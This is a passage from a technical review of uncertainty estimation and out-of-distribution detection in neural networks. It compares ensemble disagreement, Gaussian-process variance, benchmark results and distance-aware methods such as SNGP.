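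Lemmel and colleagues trained three ensembles to imitate an expert controller of a four-legged robot. Members received 50% of the inputs in the first ensemble, 70% in the second and 100% in the third. After a constant offset was added to the sensor that measures the angle between the body and one leg, none of the ensembles could make the robot walk. The system combined the members' proposed actions, giving more weight to members with lower predicted variance, and adjusted every member towards the combined action after each step. Over 100 episodes, the 50% and 70% ensembles recovered to nearly their original performance, but the 100% ensemble did not. Without the adjustment, none recovered, so hiding inputs was necessary in this test but not sufficient.

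When Lemmel and colleagues instead set another joint sensor to zero, an ensemble with 50% visibility recovered only partly. They ran all these tests in simulation and did not try several different faults at once. They also measured recovery of control, so the experiment doesn't show how well disagreement would have detected the faults.

The method depends on redundant inputs, because a member without data from one sensor must compute its action from the others. It also assumes that members output high variance when their actions are unreliable, which networks often fail to do on unfamiliar inputs. The adjustment makes the members' actions more similar whether or not the combined action is right, so it can remove the disagreement that would otherwise trigger a fallback. Hiding inputs would help with the blue wrapping only if colour came from a channel that some members could work without.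 In an ordinary photograph, the blue is spread over thousands of pixels, so a member given a random half of them still receives blue pixels.

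## Whether epistemic uncertainty tracks unfamiliarity

Better training or a better architecture could, in principle, fix most of the failures described so far. But some researchers doubt that even perfect epistemic uncertainty would detect OOD inputs. Much of the field's testing assumes it would. For example, Hofman and colleagues rate the methods in *probly* by how well they separate OOD images from familiar ones, because they expect proper epistemic uncertainty to be higher on data the model has never seen.

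Epistemic uncertainty at an input is the disagreement among the hypotheses that remain plausible after training. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this uncertainty detects OOD inputs only if the hypotheses agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee that they will disagree on OOD inputs.

### Two candidate functions

Their thought experiment has only two candidate functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from $g$ on a bounded range of inputs. Once the data rule out $h$, no uncertainty remains about the function at any input, inside or outside that range.

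For example, let $h(x) = g(x) + 1$, give both functions equal prior probability, and add noise with variance 1 to every measurement. Before any measurements, the variance of the function's value is 0.25 everywhere. If $g$ is the true function, each measurement adds 0.5 on average to the log odds in its favour, so after 20 measurements the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1. The variance is then about 0.00005, both near the data and a thousand units away from it. A detector that uses this variance as its score gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

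The certainty is justified because, by assumption, there is no third function. Evidence against a function counts against it at every input, so data can remove uncertainty far from where they lie, and a lack of nearby data does not by itself imply uncertainty. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so the functions that fit the data can disagree away from it. The prior determines how these functions behave there, and therefore whether they disagree.

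### Better predictions without an alarm

A good prior can improve predictions and also remove the rise in uncertainty that would signal an unfamiliar input. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two GPs to data with a known periodic pattern, one with the Gaussian kernel and one with a periodic kernel. Under the periodic kernel, the function has exactly the same value at inputs one period apart, so the predictive variance repeats too and is as low ten periods beyond the data as it is among them. With the Gaussian kernel, the variance rises outside the data as usual.

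| Measure | Gaussian kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on held-out data | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |

The periodic kernel halved the average error, although the two ranges overlap. It also had the higher marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the training data. People often choose the kernel with the highest marginal likelihood, which here would mean picking the model whose uncertainty does not reveal OOD inputs.

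D'Angelo and Henning connect this to a known upper bound on a model's error on new data. The bound is tighter when the model fits the training data well and its posterior stays close to its prior. The posterior can stay closer if the prior already excludes most wrong functions. High uncertainty away from the data instead requires a prior that allows many functions. They conclude only that the two aims can conflict, and their example has a single input dimension.

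When a Gaussian process assigns low variance to an unfamiliar input, the harm depends on whether its prior is right. Suppose a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel predicts a harbour's tides from the time. Next month lies outside the training data, but the tides will repeat closely enough for the model to predict them, so flagging next month as unfamiliar would be a nuisance. If a new breakwater changes the tides, the predictions become wrong but the variance stays just as low, because the prior allows only periodic functions and the posterior therefore does too. D'Angelo and Henning deliberately set aside this kind of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from choosing the wrong family of models.

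They also propose a way to check whether a model's uncertainty follows the input density. One generates inputs at which the model is certain and compares them with the training data, rather than testing a few OOD datasets, which can never cover everything unfamiliar. For the tide model, this check would produce dates centuries away.

The trade-off also appears when engineers start by improving detection. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images. The classifier became better at detecting most of the datasets with new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes fell by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as added noise or photographs from another collection.

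### A question about labels

Li and colleagues also object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is correct, whereas OOD detection is about whether the input came from a different distribution. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) notes that the answers to these two questions, one about labels and the other about inputs, need not correlate.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. The dogs apparently shared some of the features that separate trucks from cars, like the aeroplane in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet had a similar problem with photographs of striped textures, which confidence-based scores detected about as well as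 chance.

They found the same with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs written from image captions, so the scores were practically useless for detection. This is a failure only if the aim is to detect a new source, because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels and the model could still have judged many of them correctly. The result for the dogs is a failure even without that aim, because both of the network's possible answers are wrong.

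All these tests used single networks, and an ensemble could do better on the dogs if its members had learned different features. Li and colleagues reply that as in-distribution data accumulate without limit, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, no input would then count as OOD, which is absurd.

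To illustrate the argument, they took image features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, until it worked about as well as detection with a single set of weights.

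*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) cites this objection but still uses OOD detection to test its uncertainty estimates.

### What in-distribution data leave open

The argument from unlimited data works only if the data determine the function everywhere, including in regions without data. This condition is plausible in the linear-layer experiment, because the features are fixed and only a few weights per feature remain to be learned. It also holds for the two candidate functions. It fails for other models, such as the robot's ensemble, which was trained only at the usual payload and never learned the weight for other payloads. More examples at the usual payload would not have helped.

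Young's two-region example, in which data from one region carry no information about the other, corresponds exactly to the thought experiment with two functions. In a noisy version, labels in the unseen region match the hidden bit 90% of the time, and the true mutual information there is 0.368 nats no matter how much data comes from the first region. In-distribution data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young constructed two GPs that are indistinguishable within the range of the training data but vary by different amounts outside it. The mutual information about which one is correct, measured just outside the range, rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 points to 32.

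D'Angelo and Henning also accept that uncertainty outside the support of the training distribution may remain even with unlimited data, although they question whether to call it "epistemic" in that case. So Li and colleagues are right that epistemic uncertainty can vanish on OOD inputs, but they don't show that it must.

Ensemble members may agree even where true epistemic uncertainty remains. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy two-region problem, their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The networks learned from many versions of the problem with different hidden bits, so the prediction with the lowest average loss was 50/50, and every member converged to it. The entropy of that shared prediction was 0.693 nats, the maximum, so a detector based on total entropy would have flagged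 the uncertainty that disagreement missed.

Another of Young's results is more relevant to an ordinary deep ensemble, because its members all train on one fixed dataset. For linear models with more weights than examples, the variance among members at any input is proportional to $\alpha^2$, the variance of the starting weights. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, the correct posterior variance has the same formula with $\tau^2$ in place of $\alpha^2$. Starting weights with a tenth of the right standard deviation therefore make the variance among members a hundred times too small. Young treats this as evidence that disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of the uncertainty. The error matters less for OOD detection because, as with the fitted scale of a GP, it doesn't change AUROC, though a threshold taken from theory would be badly wrong.

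### Novelty and error

The best defence of epistemic uncertainty is that it shouldn't track novelty perfectly. If a model correctly extends what it has learned to a new situation, flagging that situation as unfamiliar only makes the model less useful. Li and colleagues themselves say that many users would prefer a medical classifier that works on scans from another hospital to one that merely flags them.

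Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor's real task is to reject wrong predictions, and that OOD detection is a stand-in for it. Their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier show how far the two tasks differ. The network was correct on 93.7% of the original test images and on 55.2% of the same images after a threefold increase in brightness. For 10,000 images of each kind, that gives:

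| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original images (familiar) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened images (unfamiliar) | 5,520 | 4,480 |

Familiar images that the network classifies correctly don't need to be flagged. Those it misclassifies may be ambiguous, like the fork in the road, or the model may have learned the wrong rule for them. Among the unfamiliar images, the network correctly labels an overexposed truck but mislabels an overexposed ship as a plane and a dog as a truck.

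A perfect novelty detector would flag every image in the second row. It would catch 88% of the errors but also reject 5,520 correct predictions. The share of errors it catches depends on how common unfamiliar images are. With only 100 brightened images added to the 10,000 originals, it would catch about 45 of the 675 errors, or 7%.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures. When the OOD images came from new classes, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, so the detector never rejected a correct prediction. It still missed more than 7% of all errors in most of these tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images, which the detector accepted. It missed a larger share when the OOD images involved changed conditions or small alterations designed to fool the network.

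They add that error is easier to define than novelty. Tripling the brightness cuts accuracy sharply, but doubling it leaves accuracy at 80.4%, and there is no clear level at which the images become OOD. Anyone with labelled images can count errors. However, labels are available only in testing, and the test set may not include the conditions that later cause errors.

Counting errors also rewards lucky guesses. A two-class model that guesses on an unfamiliar input is right half the time, and in those cases a monitor that stopped it would be marked as raising a false alarm. For safety, the relevant quantity is the probability of error before the outcome is known, but even that is not always well defined. Henning notes that the true relation between inputs and outputs exists only where data can occur. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests age-estimation models on pictures in which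 software detected a face but which show no photographed human face. No age is correct for such a picture, so an alarm is the only good response.

### Which signal reacts to which case

Since GP variance with fixed kernel parameters depends only on the inputs, it resembles a novelty detector whose idea of distance comes from the kernel. Ensemble disagreement depends on the members' predictions, so it is closer to an error detector. In principle, the signals behave as follows:

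| Signal | Familiar, wrong | Unfamiliar, right | Unfamiliar, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect novelty detector | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| GP variance | Flags only where data are sparse or noisy | Flags if the kernel treats the input as distant | Flags if the kernel treats the input as distant |
| Ensemble disagreement | Flags if members differ | Passes if members generalise alike | Flags unless members share the error |
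| Entropy of the averaged prediction | Flags ambiguity and disagreement | Passes if members are confident and agree | Flags unless members confidently share the error |

The last signal includes aleatoric uncertainty, which doesn't help detect novelty but is useful for avoiding errors. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that a model that can abstain on a fixed share of inputs should do so where its expected loss is highest. That expected loss is the total uncertainty, not only the epistemic part. If the loss counts mistakes, the expected loss equals one minus the largest averaged class probability.

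In the earlier example, the expected error rate is 50% both when the two members each predict 50/50 and when they predict 99/1 and 1/99, so a system designed to avoid mistakes should abstain equally readily on both inputs. A detector based on mutual information would accept the 50/50 input. In GP regression, the expected squared error is $V(x) + \sigma^2$. If the noise variance is constant, this ranks inputs exactly as $V(x)$ does, so the choice between epistemic and total uncertainty affects only the threshold.

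These results assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, which is least likely on OOD inputs. In the same paper, mutual information detected OOD images better than the two other epistemic scores, but Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier caution that this result may depend on the kind of shift.

If every ensemble member confidently makes the same mistake, the model's outputs will not reveal it, but a check on the input alone might if the input is unfamiliar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore reserve the name "OOD monitor" for checks on the input itself and classify ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as monitors of model error. For a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, they run three checks in sequence. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the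 approved approach, the second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images, and the third examines the detection network's internal values. Camera blur does not change the aircraft's position, so only the second and third checks can detect it.

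## What experiments show about disagreement as a detector

Most experiments find that deep ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks, but they conflict on whether disagreement is the reason. An ensemble also averages its members' predictions, which could improve detection even if the amount of disagreement carried no information. Testing this requires comparing disagreement with another score from the same ensemble, such as the members' average entropy.

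### Early evidence and the usual explanation

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues that compared uncertainty methods on shifted data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that ensembles stayed more accurate and better calibrated than the other methods, and were less overconfident. They became a gold standard for high-risk uses.

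These results measure the accuracy and calibration of the averaged prediction, so they don't show how well disagreement among members separates shifted inputs from familiar ones. Researchers still often attributed the results to disagreement, arguing that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Two papers from 2022 tested this explanation.

### Variance on shifted images

Abe and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the members' class probabilities. They used a counterpart of the entropy decomposition in which the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, the probability that two labels drawn from $p$ differ:

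$$\underbrace{1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(1-\sum_k p_{m,k}^2\Bigr)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For two members that predict 99/1 and 1/99, the total is 0.50, of which 0.48 is variance.

The experiments used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted images showed the same classes as the training data under different conditions. Some were new photographs collected using the original procedure, some came from another collection, and some had artificial blur or fog.

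Variance was usually higher on the shifted images, as the standard explanation predicts. But shifted images also make each member less certain on its own, so Abe and colleagues compared only images with the same average member uncertainty. The difference then almost disappeared, and in every test the remaining gap in expected variance was either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

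A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the variance averages 0.01 on images that are easy for the members and 0.10 on hard ones, whether or not the images are shifted. If 10% of the original images and 40% of the shifted ones are hard, the average variance is 0.019 on the originals and 0.046 on the shifted images. The average more than doubles only because the shifted set contains more hard images, which the members' own uncertainty already shows.

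Variance could therefore still work as a detector in these tests, but it adds almost nothing to the average of the members' individual uncertainties, which a single network might provide.

Abe and colleagues also explain variance as the improvement that comes from averaging the members' predictions. They measure this with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. For every image, whatever its label, the members' average Brier score exceeds the ensemble's by exactly the variance. They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of nearly equal performance. Image by image, the two improved on a single small network by strongly correlated amounts, so members tend to disagree on images where a bigger network would do better.

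They accept that an ensemble outperforms its own members, but they claim that a larger single network can provide the same benefits. They say this also holds under distribution shift, where an ensemble's performance follows from its performance on familiar data, just as a single network's does.

### Mutual information on unfamiliar classes

All of Abe and colleagues' shifted images belonged to known classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested images whose classes were absent from training. They trained five networks with ResNet-50, a standard image architecture, on 200 ImageNet classes, using a different random seed for each. The nine OOD sets ranged from other ImageNet classes that resembled the training classes to medical images and random noise. One set came from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of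 wild species.

| Score | FPR@95, similar classes | FPR@95, iNaturalist | AUROC, iNaturalist | FPR@95, mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 82% | 59% | 0.896 | 62% |
| Energy, one network | 83% | 46% | 0.908 | 48% |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 84% | 90% | 0.820 | 79% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 81% | 57% | 0.911 | 58% |
| Average member entropy | 80% | 52% | 0.917 | 57% |
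| Average member energy | 80% | 40% | 0.924 | 43% |

A threshold on mutual information that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted nine in ten iNaturalist images. The same kind of threshold on a single network's entropy accepted far fewer, with a fifth of the computation. The ensemble's other scores beat the matching single-network scores on average, so the ensemble improved detection, but not through its disagreement. On iNaturalist, the average member entropy had an FPR@95 of 52%. Adding mutual information to it, which gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, raised the FPR@95 to 57%.

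The gap was much smaller on the similar classes, where every score missed at least 80% of the OOD images.

### Uncertain members cannot disagree confidently

Xia and Bouganis explain the result by noting that mutual information is high only if members make confident predictions that conflict. On most of the unfamiliar images, each member was uncertain by itself, so few confident predictions could conflict.

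In an example with two classes and two ensemble members, the familiar image below might show two objects, with each member confidently predicting a different one. On the unfamiliar image, both members give each class a probability near one half.

| Image | Members' predictions | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Entropy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
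| Unfamiliar | 60/40 and 40/60 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |

Average member entropy correctly ranks the unfamiliar image higher. Mutual information ranks the familiar image higher, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is the same for both. A few familiar images like this one lower AUROC only slightly, because AUROC counts all pairs equally. They worsen FPR@95 much more, because the threshold must be above 95% of familiar scores. This may be why mutual information seems reasonably good on iNaturalist by AUROC but almost useless by FPR@95.

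Like Abe and colleagues, Xia and Bouganis compared images with equal average member entropy. Mutual information had a similar distribution on these images whether they were familiar or OOD. It was slightly higher on photographs of textures, the only set they discuss where including it helped detection. Mutual information also varied much less from image to image than the average entropy, so the entropy of the averaged prediction mostly followed the average entropy.

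Mutual information performed best on ImageNet-O, a collection of OOD images that its makers chose because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images make each ensemble member confident, which allows the members' predictions to conflict. They point to a similar case in machine translation, where models sometimes copy an unfamiliar sentence with high confidence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement detected those failures.

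The exception matters for safety because a single network's entropy misses confident errors. However, the choice of images may favour disagreement, because the makers looked for images that fooled one particular network, and other networks need not make the same mistake. If every ensemble member relies on the same shortcut, as with the blue-wrapped pallets, confidence is high and disagreement is low.

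### Ensembles as averaged detectors

Xia and Bouganis propose an explanation for why ensembles detect better that doesn't rely on disagreement. They treat each member, together with a score such as entropy, as a separate detector. The five detectors make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes, just as averaging class probabilities improves accuracy.

Suppose each ensemble member's score is on average 1 higher for OOD inputs than for familiar ones, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. A single member has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging five members raises it to 0.94 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.78 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The gain in the experiment was similarly modest. Mean AUROC rose from 0.860 for one network's entropy to 0.881 for the average over five.

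On this account, ensemble members still need to differ, because averaging cannot cancel a mistake they all make. But their differences help by cancelling errors, and the amount of disagreement on a particular image need not indicate whether the image is unfamiliar.

Xia and Bouganis support the account mathematically by converting each score into a probability that the input is OOD. The logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average loss. The same is not guaranteed for AUROC or FPR@95, so the evidence that averaging improves the ranking comes from experiments.

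If this account is right, averaging should also help with scores other than entropy. Averaging energy across the ensemble lowered the average FPR@95 from 48% for one network to 43%, the best result in the comparison. On the similar ImageNet classes, however, average energy had an AUROC of 0.776, lower than the 0.798 for average member entropy.

### Newer image benchmarks

More recent results look better for disagreement. In the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They scored each deep ensemble of ten members by mutual information. The far OOD images for ImageNet were textures and iNaturalist photographs. The AUROCs, averaged over three runs, include these:

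| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| One network, temperature-scaled | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

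The ensemble beat the single network in all four columns, but on ImageNet much simpler methods came close or did better. Temperature scaling divides one network's logits by a constant fitted on held-out familiar data. It gained more than the ensemble on near images and more than half as much on far ones. A Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian distribution around one trained network's weights, matched the ensemble on both.

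The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks and differs only in how it computes a score from their predictions. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns to each class, then computes the lowest and highest entropy among all predictions within those limits. The score is the difference between these two entropies. Changing the score in this way raised AUROC by 0.017 on near ImageNet images, whereas going from one network to ten had raised it by 0.006.

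The ten ImageNet members varied less than ensemble members usually do, because they all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, each member started from its own random weights, and the gain on near images was larger, at 0.029. The two tests also differ in data and architecture, so the starting weights may not explain the larger gain. A CIFAR-10 variant that used less compute, with ten output layers on one shared network, had an AUROC of about 0.50, a clear case of epistemic collapse.

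Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier compared ways of measuring disagreement in December 2025. They trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed three scores from the same predictions:

| OOD images | Mutual information | Variance of probabilities | Disagreement about the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenery) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

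The last score is zero whenever all members favour the same class, however much their confidence differs. For example, two members that predict 99/1 and 51/49 count as fully agreeing. In the *probly* benchmark, this score also did worst for deep ensembles. The gap between mutual information and variance in that benchmark was wider on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For images of near classes in one ImageNet set, AUROC was 0.849 with mutual information and 0.787 with variance.

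The two benchmarks got different results with the same architecture and score on some of the same images. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.901 on CIFAR-100 in *probly* and 0.860 in the earlier comparison, which used half as many members and a different training schedule. The single network in *probly* reached 0.872, better than the earlier ensemble of five, so details of training can matter as much as whether one uses an ensemble.

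The two benchmarks show that ensembles can detect OOD inputs better than single networks and that mutual information is a good measure of disagreement. Neither reports the average member entropy of its ensembles as an OOD score, so the results don't show that disagreement is what makes the ensembles better, and they don't contradict Xia and Bouganis on that point.

### Hospital records

In a test on medical data, disagreement did outperform a measure of total uncertainty. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, using 44 measurements per patient. The training set had about 40,000 records, and 8.6% of patients died. The OOD inputs were records of about 5,400 newborns.

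Bayesian neural networks, which sample their weights from an approximate posterior, had an AUROC of 0.802 with mutual information and 0.688 with softmax confidence. With only two classes, confidence and entropy rank inputs identically, so if the confidence came from the averaged prediction, as in the paper's other medical experiment, the entropy of that prediction would also score 0.688. In that case, using mutual information to separate out the disagreement improved detection considerably, the opposite of what happened on ImageNet.

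A deep ensemble on the same records had an AUROC of 0.752 with mutual information, 0.750 with the variance of the probabilities, and 0.753 with a new score proposed by Toure and Stephens. Their score, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)/\bar p_k$, approximates mutual information. For two classes, it reduces to the formula from Jain and Bates. For the Bayesian networks, it raised AUROC from 0.802 to 0.815. Changing from an ensemble to a Bayesian network thus raised AUROC more than changing the measure of disagreement did.

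A large average increase in a score is weak evidence of good detection. The ensemble's variance averaged 2.72 times as high on newborns as on familiar patients, the largest ratio of the three scores, yet it had the lowest AUROC. Variance showed the same pattern in the Bayesian networks, where most patients in both groups had scores near zero and a few had very high ones, so the groups overlapped heavily despite their different means.

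Splitting their score by class shows where the signal came from. In the Bayesian networks, the part for survival was 2.15 times as high on newborns as on familiar patients, while the part for death was only 1.30 times as high. Using only the part for death, the clinically critical class, would have lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.740.

### Simulated airflow around cars

Tangsali and colleagues compared OOD scores on a regression task from engineering simulation. They trained networks to predict the pressure and friction that air exerts on a car's surface, using 3,252 car shapes with sloping fastback rears. They then tested the networks on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars. Each car's OOD score was the predicted standard deviation averaged over its surface, computed for a five-member ensemble, for Monte Carlo dropout and for a network with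 a Gaussian process (GP) output layer.

Each member of this ensemble outputs one value at each point and no variance, so there is no counterpart to average member entropy, and disagreement is the only uncertainty score the predictions provide. The simulations are deterministic, so the same car always has the same correct answer and there is no measurement noise to confuse with unfamiliarity.

Of the two new body styles, estate cars were harder to predict than notchbacks. The ensemble's relative error in pressure was 0.280 on estates and 0.213 on notchbacks, compared with 0.208 on fastbacks. A perfect novelty detector would flag both new styles, whereas an error detector should react mainly to the estates. In an illustration from the same test, the GP's uncertainty was concentrated around the changed rear of the car and strongest on the estate.

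All three methods generally assigned higher uncertainty where their errors were larger. But Tangsali and colleagues found that no method was best overall, because the ranking changed with the dataset and the property they measured. A method could have well-calibrated error bars and still rank difficult cars poorly.

They also check whether uncertainty grows in proportion to error, which AUROC doesn't measure. They divide the factor by which uncertainty grows under shift by the factor by which error grows. If the error doubles while the uncertainty rises by half, the ratio is 0.75. The uncertainty could then separate the new cars perfectly and still understate how much worse the predictions have become.

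### Why the results conflict

Mutual information performed almost equally well in the two ImageNet experiments. Its AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.820 in Xia and Bouganis's ensemble and 0.815 in *probly*. The single-network baselines differed much more. Averaged over textures and iNaturalist, a single network scored 0.892 with entropy in the first experiment but only 0.779 in the second. Disagreement therefore looks poor in one paper and good in the other, even though it performed about the same in both.

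Part of the difference between the single networks may come from the number of classes. With 1,000 classes instead of 200, more of the familiar photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes them ambiguous. The number of classes can't explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues measured 0.852 for softmax probability on far images with all 1,000 classes. The training recipe and the exact score used probably also contribute.

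Ambiguity in the familiar data could also explain the hospital result. Death in intensive care is hard to predict, so total uncertainty is high for many familiar patients. Suppose two ensemble members both give an adult a 40% risk of death but give a newborn risks of 5% and 25%. A detector should score the newborn higher, but the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.673 for the adult and 0.423 for the newborn. Mutual information ranks them correctly, at zero for the adult and 0.042 for the newborn.

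Mutual information works here because the members agree about how uncertain the adult's outcome is, whereas it failed in the earlier two-class example because they disagreed about the ambiguous familiar image. Disagreement can thus be expected to help when the familiar data are noisy but plentiful enough for the members to learn the same probabilities. When most familiar inputs have a clear answer, the members' own entropy is already low on them, and it has an advantage over disagreement on unfamiliar inputs for which every member gives an uncertain prediction.

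Toure and Stephens tested part of this idea by replacing 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should ideally raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing mutual information. For Bayesian networks with a simplified, low-rank posterior, trained end to end, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. On clothing images, the average change was 0.11% for a full-rank version and 0.10% for Monte Carlo dropout. When they trained only a low-rank Bayesian output layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network, the change was 0.74% to 1.83%. They note that concurrent work found a similar weakness in pretrained deep ensembles. Disagreement may therefore lose its advantage on noisy data when ensemble members inherit their features from one pretrained network, as is common with large models.

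The usefulness of disagreement also depends on the kind of shift. Disagreement did best on the ImageNet-O images, where single networks tend to be confidently wrong, and added almost nothing on blurred or recollected photographs of known classes. Engineers rarely know in advance which kind of shift they will meet, but a classifier ensemble's mutual information, average member entropy and average energy all come from the same forward passes. Computing all three therefore takes almost no extra computation once the ensemble exists.

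## Networks built to know their distance from the data

A Gaussian process (GP) compares a new input with the training inputs, which ensemble disagreement does not do. But distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what images show, so several methods use one network to turn each input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, its *features* $h(x)$, and put a GP on the features. The kernel becomes $k(h(x), h(x'))$, and one run of the network gives both a prediction and a variance. These methods aim for distance awareness, meaning that the model's uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data.

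The best-known version is *deep kernel learning*, which usually trains the network and the kernel together. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications from biological sequence design to autonomous vehicles.

### Feature collapse

Training a classifier rewards features that separate the training classes but provides no incentive to keep other information about the input. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) points out that discarding information can even improve performance on the training distribution. The network may then map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. This is called *feature collapse*, and a GP that receives only the features cannot detect it.

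Suppose the robot's training data all have the usual payload, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the differences from its usual speed and payload. If the network computes only the feature $h = x_1$, then after one noise-free observation at $(0,0)$, a GP with the Gaussian kernel and length scale 1 has variance $1-e^{-x_1^2}$, which is zero at the usual speed for every payload. With the two features $x_1$ and $0.5x_2$, the variance at the usual speed and a payload difference of 4 would be 0.98. Both sets of features give the same predictions at the usual payload, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the collapse.

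Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues show this in real networks in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The feature-space densities of clothing and digits overlapped in two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet-18 trained to preserve distances. Because both the architecture and the training changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving distances.

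### SNGP step by step

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, is the standard attempt to prevent collapse. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, motivate it with a chatbot that answers questions about the weather but can receive a message on any topic. Training data reveal nothing about the right output for other topics, so they look for the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss. For $K$ classes and common proper scoring rules, it is

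$$p(y\mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x) + \bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution. If a two-class model predicts 90/10 and $q(x)$ is 0.5, the best prediction is 70/30. The model therefore needs some way to estimate $q(x)$, and Jeremiah Liu and colleagues argue that this requires distance awareness.

The formal definition makes uncertainty increase with the average squared distance from $x$ to the training inputs. This average equals the squared distance from $x$ to the data's mean, plus a constant. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes uncertainty lowest at the empty centre of a ring of data. The variance of a GP with the Gaussian kernel is high there, which better fits the informal idea of distance from the data.

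SNGP's first change is to the hidden layers, which should satisfy

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

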